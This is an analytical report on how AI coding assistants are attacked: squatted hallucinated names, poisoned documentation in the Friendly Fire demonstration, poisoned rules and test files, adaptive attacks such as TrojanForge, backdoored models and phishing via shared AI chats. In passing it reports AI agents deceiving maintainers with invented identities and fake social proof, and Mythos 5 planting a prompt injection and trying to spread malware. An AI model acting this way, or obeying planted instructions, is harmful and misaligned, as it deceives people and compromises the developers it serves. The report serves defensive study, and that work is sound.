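Spira and colleagues then tested the whole attack. They registered the owner's name that models most often invented for one project, a program for using Apple's AirPods with other companies' devices. To avoid harming anyone who downloaded it by accident, they put a harmless copy of the genuine project under that name and added the malicious instructions only to copies on their own test machine. All six coding assistants ran the researchers' code in at least some trials.

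A wrong name only gets the attacker's file onto the machine. The assistant must still follow the instructions inside it, and in many trials it did not. The researchers never uploaded anything malicious, so they did not test whether GitHub would have found and removed a malicious file.

The same problem affects skills, which are bundles of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that users add to an assistant. The researchers examined ClawHub, a public catalogue of skills for OpenClaw and similar assistants. A skill's displayed name often differs from the identifier needed to install it, so the assistant has to work it out. Across 14 skills, 127 of 140 installation requests led to an identifier that nobody had registered. For the catalogue's second most downloaded skill, four models chose the same unregistered identifier in 38 of 40 attempts.

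### Security reviewers turned by the code they review

A cautious developer might ask an AI agent to check an unfamiliar project before using it. In a demonstration called Friendly Fire, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf showed that this check can itself start an attack. Both are from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the rush to use AI for cyber defence.

The researchers copied geopy, an open-source library for looking up places on maps, and added a few files. One passage in the documentation recommended a script for finding security problems. The script appeared to run standard checking tools, but it also started a hidden program disguised as another checker. No part of the library used this program, so just installing the library would probably never have run it.

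The researchers then asked Claude Code and Codex to perform security testing on the folder. Both agents found the recommended script, examined it, judged it safe and ran it. AI Now Institute reports that the attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. It also worked on Codex with GPT-5.5, although the researchers had designed it for Claude.

Both products were using a mode in which an AI classifier reviews actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. The classifier let the script run without asking the user. Running a security checker is a natural part of a security review, so the action fitted this task, though it would have looked odd during most others. The documentation recommended the script much as a real project might, with no blunt order to execute anything.

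In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the hidden program did not match its supposed source code. Both models still ran the program. A human security reviewer would normally treat either discovery as a reason to stop.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had earlier refused hackerbot-claw's instructions to deface a project twice, but in this case it ran the disguised program, which looked useful for the task. Its earlier refusals therefore don't show that it will recognise a well-disguised attack.

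The researchers' attack also worked through instruction files, which Claude Code and Codex treat differently from other documents. The researchers suspect that the agents give these files extra leeway even in an untrusted project. But the main version of the attack used ordinary documentation, so blocking unknown instruction files would not have stopped it.

AI Now concludes that nobody can fix the flaw within the model, and advises against letting any AI agent read untrusted material if it can also run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. The experiment supports the advice more directly than the conclusion. It shows that a request to inspect a project can lead an agent to run it, which defeats the purpose of inspecting it first. But a successful attack on four models can't establish what future models will do, and the researchers say they repeated the attack successfully many times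 without giving a failure rate.

### Software flaws that need no persuasion

Some poisoned files would work even if the language model never made a mistake. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw, CVE-2025-65099, in which a poisoned configuration file could run code before this question appeared, without the developer typing a request. The model was not involved, so training it to be more careful would not have helped.

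This is an ordinary software error. The program acted on a file before checking whether it should. Liu and colleagues report similar flaws in Codex, Cursor and the Zed editor. Many of these flaws could also take effect before a start-up warning. They don't say whether Anthropic has fixed CVE-2025-65099. According to AI Now, Anthropic released three patches within six months for attacks through configuration files.

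Attackers can also exploit add-ons if the assistant does not check which version it is running. Maloyan and Namiot describe a "rug pull", in which an add-on changes its behaviour after the user has approved it, so the assistant runs code the user never approved. Locking each add-on to the approved version and requiring new approval for any change would prevent this without changing the model.

Other cases combine a software flaw with a misled model. Cursor lets users list the commands it may run without asking. In versions before 2.3, commands built into the terminal program could run without approval even when this list was empty (CVE-2026-22708), though an attacker still had to get the model to write such a command. In versions before 2.0, hidden text on a web page Cursor visited could lead it to run commands without approval (CVE-2026-31854).

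A patch for one of these flaws blocks one way around a check, but it doesn't make the model less likely to follow the next planted instruction, which may ask for something the rules allow.

### Triggers built into the model

A coding assistant may also obey an attacker because its model has been tampered with. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that such a model can behave normally until a trigger phrase appears, then do what the attacker chose. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reported that researchers had created such a model by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining and causes an agent to run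 an attacker's command when it meets the trigger. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned training data and poisoned saved copies of a model can produce a similar result. A file aimed at a tampered model may need to contain only the trigger, which would be hard to recognise as an attack. But the attacker must first get developers to use that model, which is usually much harder than posting a file. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can detect the edited neurons.

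### Which weaknesses have been fixed?

Most of the flaws that have a definite fix are ones where a particular check failed. The table shows the published status of the main examples.

| Weakness | Product | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Leak through commands that needed no approval (CVE-2025-55284) | Claude Code | Fixed in June 2025 |
| Assistant could switch on its own automatic approval (CVE-2025-53773) | GitHub Copilot | Patched in August 2025 |
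| Website text could trigger commands without approval (CVE-2026-31854) | Cursor | Affects versions before 2.0 |
| Built-in commands bypassed the list of allowed commands (CVE-2026-22708) | Cursor | Affects versions before 2.3 |
| Set-up error that led to a harmful download | Claude Code | No fix reported |
| Unregistered names in llms.txt files | Claude, Codex, Hermes | Companies did not respond to requests for comment |
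| HalluSquatting | Nine assistants, including Cursor and Gemini CLI | Google filed a bug; ClawHub was considering changes; most others judged it out of scope |
| Friendly Fire | Claude Code, Codex | Outside both companies' disclosure policies; no fix reported |

Spira and colleagues received replies between February and May 2026 that help explain why some cases were not fixed. GitHub said that letting people create repositories under available names is expected behaviour, and that the risk comes from AI models and the tools built on them. Cursor's reward programme for security reports excludes prompt injection. Anthropic said that its programme excludes hallucinations and that the affected assistants were other companies' products. OpenClaw's maintainers argued that a user who installs a skill has chosen to trust it.

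The attack depends on several products working together, and each organisation could point to a step it did not control. Each reply makes some sense when its product is considered alone, since GitHub did register the name correctly and OpenClaw did install what its model requested. OpenClaw's argument is the weakest, because the user had asked for a different skill and never chose to trust the attacker's.

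The makers of NanoClaw, another assistant in the tests, gave a more technical reason. They assume that an attacker may take over an agent, so they run each agent in a container. The researchers' code had stayed inside its container, which the makers considered evidence that the design worked. The container limits the damage to the rest of the machine, but they say an attacker can still take any data that the agent has access to.

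ClawHub agreed that invented names are a supply-chain risk. It said registering one is not enough for an attack, because ClawHub scans new skills and blocks malicious ones, but it was considering reserving the riskiest names and checking requests more carefully before installation. Spira and colleagues cite other research in which fairly simple techniques got past such scanners.

Products can also become safer without anyone declaring a vulnerability. With Gemini 3 Flash, the January 2026 version of Cursor's command-line tool made up the address of the AirPods project in 65% to 75% of runs, depending on the wording of the request. By April, when the researchers asked the tool to download the project, it searched the web in 95% of runs and the error rate was 5.6%. When they asked it to print the download command instead, it still got the address wrong in 90% of runs.

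## How often do poisoned files work, and whom have they harmed?

In experiments, poisoned files have worked in anywhere from under 1% to more than 90% of attempts, depending on the assistant, the developer's request and how hard the attacker tried. Two attacks on real users that came to light in October 2026 did much less damage than one might expect from the higher rates. In one, a security company stopped a coding assistant from installing a malicious package on a customer's machine before any of the code ran. In the other, an altered copy of the Claude Code extension reached up to 5,000 users of the Cursor editor. It sent the attacker details of their computers, but on most of them it could not open the remote access it was built for.

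### Poisoned rules files

Liu and colleagues built a system called AIShellJack to test poisoned rules files, and its attacks had success rates between 41% and 84%. Its 314 attack instructions cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack did not count as successful if the assistant discussed it without carrying it out.

These rates apply only once the poisoned file is in the project and the assistant has loaded it. They don't include the chance that a developer downloads such a file, which is presumably small for any one file. The rates are for Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot 1.102. Both products and the models behind them have changed a good deal since mid-2025.

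Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk of 3,984 skills from the largest public catalogues. Snyk found critical security problems, including credential theft, backdoors and data leaks, in 13.4% of them (about 530). Attackers did not necessarily write all of these, because Snyk categorised confirmed malicious skills separately. Of the confirmed malicious skills, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware, so attackers seem to be adding planted instructions to their older methods rather than replacing them.

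The scan counted skills rather than victims, and one popular skill could do more harm than hundreds that nobody installs. Liu and colleagues also write that publishing a skill takes only a text file and a week-old GitHub account, with no security review. The lack of review may not be true everywhere, since the skills catalogue ClawHub told Spira and colleagues that it scans new submissions.

### The same poisoned project, with different requests

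*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varied what the developer asked for, whereas AIShellJack varied the attack. The researchers took 20 real open-source projects written in Python, JavaScript, C or Java and added code that tried to steal a planted secret. They then gave OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.4, one of four jobs: install and build the project, run its tests, fix a reported bug or add a requested feature.

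The researchers also varied the wording of the request and the extra instructions the assistant had, and they hid the malicious code in two ways. This came to 1,920 runs, all inside containers. They counted an attack as successful only if the secret reached a server they had set up.

| Task | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 41.1% to 50.0% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 21.2% to 28.9% |
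| Add a feature | 14.8% | 11.9% to 18.2% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 6.4% to 11.5% |

Each rate comes from about 480 runs, and the intervals for running tests and fixing bugs are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues describe the effect of the task as up to 4.5-fold, but their highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of 5.3.

For three of the tasks, the researchers put the malicious code in the project's test files. The same attack succeeded 45.5% of the time on one of these tasks and 8.6% on another because the developer asked the assistant to do different things. An assistant running the tests has to run the test files, while one fixing a bug reads and changes selected parts of the project and may never run the poisoned part. Installing the project is harder to compare with these tasks because the researchers poisoned a configuration file instead.

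Zhu and colleagues also measured how often the assistant raised an alarm by calling the code suspicious, warning the user or refusing to go on. Another model, GPT-4o, judged this from the record of each run, and the researchers checked its judgements against human ones. Codex raised fewer alarms when asked to run tests than when asked to install the project. Requests to run tests started the attack most often, yet they produced few warnings. The researchers think Codex treated the test files as part of the testing setup and not as something to inspect.

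In this experiment, the harmful code was in a program that the developer had asked the assistant to run, so the attack could work without persuading the model of anything. A person who ran the same tests by hand would also have started the code. The 45.5% rate therefore measures how often the assistant runs a stranger's code without checking it first, which is a different weakness from following a stranger's written instructions.

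The pattern doesn't seem limited to one product. In a smaller comparison, Zhu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in another tool, OpenCode, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. In every combination, running the tests had the highest success rate and the fewest warnings. Codex had the highest success rates overall with either model.

The wording of the request mattered much less. To find out how people write to coding assistants, the researchers collected 1,296 prompts from screenshots on the social networks X and Xiaohongshu, kept 635 and sorted these into 15 styles. In the main experiment, they compared three of the styles with a plain baseline. Very short, vague requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by 29%, but the confidence interval runs from 2% to 49%. The true effect may also be smaller because the researchers picked the styles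 that had stood out most in a pilot.

The paper also gives two incompatible explanations for why the attack succeeds less often when the user's request is vague. According to its summary, a vague request makes the assistant stop before it reaches the malicious code. According to its results section, a vague request makes the assistant explore more thoroughly and find the code.

### Poisoning that adapts to the assistant

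*Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrojanForge, a system that hides harmful code in a genuine project and lets a coding assistant work on it. If the assistant detects the code, TrojanForge automatically tries another disguise, as a human attacker usually would after a failed attempt.

The researchers, most of them at the Chinese technology company Baidu, started with 136 clean projects in nine programming languages. They aimed at four kinds of harm: stealing data, deleting files, replacing security-related values with the attacker's own, and adding a backdoor to the project's code. An automatic check tested whether the harm had happened, so the results don't depend on a model's rating.

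TrojanForge had an overall success rate of 65% against Claude Code, 74% against OpenClaw and 75% against DeepSeek's coding tool. Backdoors succeeded more than 90% of the time on every tool. Depending on the tool, replacing values worked in 65% to 94% of cases, and theft and deletion worked in 41% to 85%. The backdoor figure is a little less alarming than it sounds, because a backdoor here is harmful code added to the project the assistant was working on. That code becomes dangerous when somebody runs or releases the project, which might be after a review.

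These are rates of eventual success, so a tool that resisted seven versions of an attack but not the eighth counts as a success for the attacker. TrojanForge needed about eight trials per project for theft and deletion, and about five for backdoors. The 65% for Claude Code therefore measures how often a persistent attacker can get through, and it is a poor guide to how often a single poisoned project would work.

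Yang and colleagues also tested a much simpler attack, which put the harmful code in a random place and tried only one disguise. Against DeepSeek's tool, it stole data from 2.9% of projects and never deleted files. The full system stole data from 76.5% of projects and deleted files in 44.1% on the same tool. This is the study's most useful comparison because only the attacker's effort changed. A product that scores well against crude attacks may do badly against careful ones, and automation makes careful attacks easier to produce.

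The system attempted 544 pairings of 136 projects with four tools. About 71% worked, and the researchers collected the resulting 384 poisoned projects into a test set called TrojanBench. They then ran each one against tools and models it had not been designed for, using four tools and 12 models in all.

Data-theft attacks developed against Claude Code worked on the other three tools 78.6% of the time on average, while attacks of the same kind developed against those tools worked on Claude Code only 32.3% of the time. Claude Code was apparently harder to fool. Theft and deletion in general were harder to achieve than backdoors, but the attacks that succeeded carried over to other tools better. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because only the best-disguised attacks had succeeded.

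TrojanBench can't show how likely an average poisoned project is to succeed, because it leaves out all the attacks that failed. It is better suited to comparing tools on the same material or checking whether a new model resists attacks that worked on an old one.

### What Anthropic's own tests found

Anthropic publishes prompt-injection results in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. VentureBeat reports two results from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. In a test where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

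So the same model was either immune or quite vulnerable, depending on where the attack reached it. A restricted environment gives an attacker fewer ways to attack than a screen full of windows does, but developers often give coding assistants far more freedom than that environment did.

In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), the same card shows that, in coding, attacks that adapt to the model's behaviour succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. However, Anthropic calls the two models broadly comparable in their resistance to such attacks. Both rates are low, but a fivefold reduction matters to someone who faces many attempts.

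About seven weeks later, Mythos 5 tried to get malware into myNetwork and planted a prompt injection for other assistants in a public bug report. A model's good score on resisting strangers' instructions is no evidence that it will treat strangers well. The June figures are also two versions out of date, because Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

### Why the percentages don't make a ranking

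Comparing these numbers to pick the safest product would be a mistake, as two figures from Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* show. That report disclosed the file in a customer's Downloads folder. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, gives the rates as more than 90% for Codex and about 50% for Claude Code.

Codex received the file that a real attacker had written for it, while Claude Code received one that Forever Security's researchers wrote after finding that Claude was much harder to fool. To succeed, the first file had to make Codex install and run a program. The second had to make Claude Code change a setting so that its traffic, including the user's login token, went to a server the researchers controlled. The two percentages don't show how either product would have handled a version of the attack used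 on the other.

The other experiments differ from one another at least as much.

| Source | Assistant or model | What the attacker supplied | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Cursor and GitHub Copilot, mid-2025 | Instructions in a rules file | Assistant ran the harmful commands | 41% to 84% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Malicious code in test or configuration files | Planted secret reached a server | 8.6% to 45.5%, by task |
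| Yang and colleagues | Claude Code, OpenClaw and DeepSeek's tool | A whole project, revised after each failure | Harm occurred in at least one trial | 65% to 75% |
| Forever Security | Codex | A real attacker's instruction file | Codex ran the attacker's program or a stand-in | Over 90% |
| Forever Security | Claude Code | The researchers' own instruction file | Login token reached a server | About 50% |
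| VentureBeat, on Anthropic's test | Opus 4.6 | Prompt injection in a restricted coding environment | Injection succeeded | 0% of 200 |
| Digital Applied, on Anthropic's test | Mythos 5 | Adaptive prompt injection in coding tasks | Injection succeeded | 0.41% |

The table lists rates of 65%, about 50%, 0.41% and zero for Claude products. All four can be correct because the tests measured different things on different versions. An attacker will do better with eight tries than with one, and a test that counts every injected command will give a higher rate than one that counts only attacks in which a stolen secret reaches a destination.

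A fair comparison needs the same files, tasks and settings for every product. Zhu and colleagues' smaller experiment and Yang and colleagues' replays come closest to this. Claude Code did better than Codex in the first and better than three other tools in the second, which agrees with Forever Security's impression that Claude Code is harder to fool. These results are some evidence in Claude Code's favour, but they apply to particular versions, and it still failed often in Yang and colleagues' tests and in Forever Security's.

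### How a small rate adds up

Suppose each encounter with a poisoned file has probability $p$ of succeeding, and the encounters are independent. The attack fails every time with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success in $n$ encounters is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At 1% per encounter, 100 encounters give $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The table gives the result for some other rates.

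| Success rate per encounter | 10 encounters | 100 encounters | 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Many developers at a company can encounter poisoned files, and an attacker may need only one success to get into the company's servers. Making an assistant ten times more resistant helps, but an attacker can cancel the improvement by reaching ten times as many people.

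An encounter here means coming across a poisoned file, which happens much less often than opening a file. Nobody has published a good estimate of how often developers come across one. Snyk's 13.4% figure isn't an estimate of this, because people don't install skills at random.

The formula also requires encounters to be independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. Real encounters are related. If one assistant in ten follows a planted instruction 10% of the time and the other nine never follow it, the average rate is still 1%. But a developer who uses the same assistant for all 100 encounters has only about a 10% chance of at least one successful attack, because nine in ten assistants are immune to that instruction.

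The expected number of successful attacks per developer is $np$, which is one in both versions of the example. When encounters are independent, many developers suffer one or two attacks, whereas in the second version most suffer none and a tenth suffer about ten each.

In Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, at least one success would have been practically certain, and about eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. The attack probably succeeded quickly in some situations and kept failing in others, however often it was repeated.

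If the newer result of 0.41% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time. The true figure for 200 attempts in the same situation is probably lower, for the reason seen with Opus 4.6.

Assuming independence can also underestimate an attacker's chances. The formula treats $p$ as fixed, but an attacker who learns from failures can raise it, as TrojanForge did. The absence of successful attacks against Opus 4.6 in the restricted coding test also doesn't rule out an attack that works occasionally. If the true success rate were 1.5%, 200 independent attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty.

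### The file in the Downloads folder

Most of the evidence on poisoned files comes from researchers attacking their own machines. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, disclosed a case on a customer's machine. Its software had stopped a coding agent mid-session from installing function-color, a malicious package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages.

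The company traced the order to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. The file was written for Codex and looked like ordinary engineering notes, with the harmful instruction near the end. Weizman and Samet, the company's researchers, say they blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran.

According to Forever Security, the prompt injection worked but the payload failed. The case is unusual because a real user's assistant had started to do what an unknown attacker wanted, whereas nobody has reported an assistant obeying the hidden text that Mythos 5 left on GitHub. The evidence is thin, since it concerns one machine and comes from one company with a product to sell.

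It is also unclear how much harm the package would have done. David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the file relied on a macOS program, while the malware campaign behind the package targets Windows. If the customer had a Mac, as the file's author seems to have assumed, the installation might have done little even if Forever Security had not intervened. npm has since removed the malicious versions.

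Nobody knows how the file got into the folder. Forever Security states in the title of its post that attackers are dropping such files from the web, and it built a demonstration in which a web page saves one without a click. The demonstration proves that this route is possible, but as David points out, it doesn't show that anyone used it against this customer.

The route is also more visible than the company suggests. According to David, the news site BleepingComputer tried the demonstration and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a download notification, while Brave asked for approval first. The user must then start a coding assistant in the Downloads folder, and Codex follows the file only if the user has worked there before. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people do start assistants there, for example to tidy the folder.

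Forever Security suggests that many people could be victims, reporting that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. The first figure seems to be a share of companies, so a company might count if just one employee did this once. Elsewhere in the same post, the company makes the much weaker claim that half of the firms it measured have employees who run these assistants. Neither claim shows how many people have a poisoned file in the folder, and only one such person is known.

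The success rates of over 90% and about 50% come from the laboratory tests that followed. Most of the Codex tests used a harmless stand-in that opens a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine. They also found that the attack changes settings for the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command, in any project. The attack could therefore continue after the user deleted the file.

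### A fake update to Claude Code

A week after Forever Security's disclosure, many more people were exposed to an attack that used a coding assistant's name but didn't depend on fooling an assistant. For about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace for editor extensions offered an altered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Anthropic had not made the altered version. Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, puts the number of affected users at 5,000 or fewer.

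The extension contained ordinary malware. It sent the attacker details such as the names of the computer and its user, the email address attached to the user's code changes, and the machine's internet address. It also gathered the names, but not the values, of environment variables, which developers often use to store passwords, and tried to give the attacker a permanent way to log in.

The attempt to allow remote logins mostly failed because it required administrator rights, which the extension did not have on most Mac and Windows machines. Cursor adds that the malicious code contained errors. On those machines, the attacker could not have logged in through the connection the malware tried to set up. But the malware left behind the attacker's login key and scripts that retried the connection about once a minute, even after the user removed the extension. Cursor later had the attacker's server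 taken offline.

Harmful code ran on people's computers and sent private information to a stranger. The 5,000 figure is an upper limit on how many people were exposed. The notice describes no confirmed login or stolen password, so there may be no one who suffered anything worse than the leaked details. Cursor still advises affected users to replace any credentials that were on the machine, since it can't rule out a later theft through the backdoor.

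The ceiling is slightly uncertain. Cursor's first notice listed one malicious version of the extension, 2.1.313. *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, a Japanese edition of the notice updated on 30 October, also lists version 2.1.312. The original count may not have included people who had installed only 2.1.312.

This attack did not need a language model to read or obey anything, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have protected these users. The attacker could have hidden the same code in a spell-checker. Claude Code was a useful disguise because many developers want it, and perhaps because they are used to updating it often. By contrast, the suspicious Trivy extension from the hackerbot-claw attacks, which Socket described as aimed at AI agents, did need a model to obey its instructions.

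### A settings file that starts by itself

Some attacks use a project's settings rather than a planted instruction or an altered extension. Google Cloud describes a malicious configuration file for the Cursor editor, found in a project folder called "coding-challenge". Cursor reads the file when the user opens the folder, and the file is designed to make the computer download and run more code. Like the software flaws that take effect before a trust warning appears, this attack doesn't depend on a model following instructions.

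An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to an attacker it already tracks. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs at once, did not flag the file for several days after someone submitted it. Judging by the folder's name, the attacker may have sent the folder to programmers as a job test, but this is a guess.

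The file shows that a known attacker has prepared an attack on users of an AI code editor, but not that anyone opened the folder. For all three cases, the table lists evidence of an attempted attack separately from evidence that anyone fell for it.

| Case | Did an assistant have to obey planted text? | Known exposure | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md file in Downloads | Yes | One customer's machine | None; monitoring software stopped the installation |
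| Altered Claude Code extension | No | At most 5,000 users, by Cursor's first count | Computer details sent to the attacker; no confirmed login |
| Malicious settings file for Cursor | No | Unknown | None confirmed |

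## Why do people and approval prompts let harmful code through?

A person could stop many of these attacks by refusing a pull request, ignoring a message or clicking "no" on an approval prompt. People often let the code through because reading it properly takes time and skill. They rely instead on things they can check quickly, such as the sender's name, what other people think of the code, whether it fixes a real problem, how urgent the request sounds and whether a tool they trust recommends it. An attacker can fake all of these. Approval prompts didn't make up for this in an experiment with 1,053 testers, who refused only about one dangerous command in seven.

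### What people go by

The agent in AISI's test invented several senders to suit its targets. A reader's summary of the technical report, posted under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, says that one agent signed off in Danish to a Danish-speaking maintainer. Using the maintainer's language suggests a shared background, and it takes a language model almost no extra work.

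When Demir called the code malware, the agent's second account contradicted the warning. AISI called this "fabricated social proof", according to SecurityBrief UK. Social proof is the tendency to treat other people's approval as evidence. This is often sensible, because a second reviewer may notice what the first missed, but it fails when one attacker controls both accounts. Fortune (2025) describes a similar trick in which attackers post fake reviews of malicious packages and extensions that imitate real ones.

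The agent's pull request, titled "Fix crash by adding fallback" (Willison, 2026), also fixed a real crash. A maintainer who checked only whether the crash was gone would have found nothing wrong.

Urgency discourages checking, and it can put heavy pressure on volunteers who already feel too slow. The clearest example is an attack years before the AISI case, in which accounts that seemed human wore down a maintainer.

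### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that many versions of Linux include. In 2024, it turned out to contain a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get in. *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024) describes a campaign of several years that seems to have involved deceiving Lasse Collin, the unpaid engineer who ran the project alone.

The attacker used the name Jia Tan. The account's first known contribution, made to another project in 2021, replaced a function with a less secure one, and nobody noticed. Jia Tan then began sending patches to XZ Utils, and by mid-May 2022 Collin had accepted four of them.

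Meanwhile, people nobody had seen before were complaining on the project's mailing list, as the programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* shows. On 19 May, "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role, adding, "It's clear that my resources are too limited". Eight days later, "Jigar Kumar" complained that a patch had been waiting for over a month. On 7 June, Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer.

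These three messages made it seem that users were suffering because Collin couldn't keep up alone, and that Jia Tan was the obvious person to help. None of them asked Collin to accept harmful code. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, treats all three names as identities meant to get him to hand over the project. Jia Tan did become a maintainer, and could then approve changes without persuading anyone.

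*Wolves in the Repository* (2025) dates the first backdoor change to 22 January 2024. Version 5.6.0 was released with the backdoor a month later and got into Fedora, a widely used version of Linux. The backdoor targeted the program that handles remote logins on many servers. Andres Freund, who did not claim to be a security researcher, made it public five weeks after the release. According to *Beneath the Mask* (2025), he had been trying to find out why logins were using so much processing power, which at first looked like an ordinary performance problem.

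Much like Jia Tan, the agent in AISI's test combined real help with invented supporters, but it tried to do in a day and a half what had taken Jia Tan more than two years. Its accounts were brand new, which a suspicious reader could notice. Jia Tan had a long record of useful work, and *Wolves in the Repository* concludes that such an attacker is still hard to tell from an enthusiastic honest contributor.

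### How persuasive are AI-written messages?

Keeping up several false identities for years takes a person a lot of work, and AI reduces that work. Researchers have measured how well AI does at a simpler task, spear phishing, in which an attacker tailors a message to its recipient.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, sent emails to 101 people recruited mainly through universities. The participants expected targeted marketing emails and did not know that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would record who clicked. An AI tool looked up each person online and wrote a message tailored to them. Of the people sent these fully automated emails, 54% clicked a link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The rate was 56% when a person helped the AI and 12% for ordinary scam emails.

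If the four groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 25 people, and the margin of error on the higher rates is around 20 percentage points. The trial is therefore good evidence that tailored emails work better than ordinary scams, but only weak evidence that AI matches human experts.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial with 7,741 employees of a German university. They used open models on their own computers to research each target and write an email, for about three cents per target. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 tailored emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each. The university told staff beforehand that a phishing exercise was coming, and it let the emails past its spam filter.

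| Type of email | Delivered | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored, written by a person | 99 | 24.2% |
| Tailored, written by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the AI's tailored emails, which is the share of emails sent. The table uses emails delivered throughout.

The researchers conclude that tailoring almost tripled the click rate, but part of this difference probably comes from who received which email. Most generic emails went to staff about whom the researchers had found nothing online, and these people clicked less often. As a check, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 staff about whom they had found information. Click rates in the six subgroups ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, averaging about 5.9%. Compared with that average, tailoring raised the rate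 by a factor of about 1.8, though this estimate is also rough because the subgroups were small.

The people with the most information about them online clicked on the AI's tailored emails about half as often as the others did. They may have been more careful, or the model may have used the extra detail poorly.

The person wrote better emails than the AI, but far fewer. At seven minutes per email, one person could write about 340 in a 40-hour week and, at a click rate of 24.2%, get about 80 clicks, while the AI's emails got 330.

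The two trials' rates differ so much partly because university staff who expect a phishing exercise are harder to fool than people who have signed up to receive emails. Neither trial measured whether anyone would run a program or accept a code change, and most people would probably hesitate longer over those than over clicking a link. But both trials used much weaker models than those available in late 2026, so an attacker today could probably do better than the AI did in either trial.

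### When the trusted source is an AI chat

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok let users publish a conversation as a web page. The page has the AI company's web address, even though a stranger chose its contents. Criminals have used such pages to get readers to run harmful commands.

On 5 December 2025, the security company Huntress investigated a Mac infected with AMOS, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. Its *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* traces the infection to a Google search about freeing up disk space. One of the top results was a shared ChatGPT conversation whose polite, step-by-step advice included a command. The Mac's owner ran the command, which downloaded the malware. Huntress found the same malicious instructions in a shared Grok conversation.

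Huntress argues that victims like this Mac owner, who pasted a malicious command from a ChatGPT page, aren't careless. The web address was genuine, the page looked like any other ChatGPT answer, and people often copy commands from sources they trust. The Mac's built-in protection didn't block the command because it doesn't inspect pasted commands. The owner missed that ChatGPT's address doesn't show who steered the conversation, or why.

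Several other campaigns worked the same way. Kaspersky (2025) found paid search ads that led people looking for ChatGPT's Atlas browser to a false installation guide. The attackers got ChatGPT to write the guide, then removed the rest of the conversation. In *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team describes shared pages that showed a fake notice that ChatGPT's website was down and sent readers to malware disguised as the desktop app.

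Another campaign mostly targeted people searching for AI developer tools. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* follows it from April to June 2026. The attackers first used fake download pages, then switched in May to shared Claude conversations, some posing as Apple Support. The malware stole saved passwords and the keys that developers use to log in to servers. Anthropic banned the accounts and disabled the conversations after Trend Micro reported them. In *The AI Attack Surface*, Huntress describes a similar attack and notes that the victim saw no misspelled address or certificate warning.

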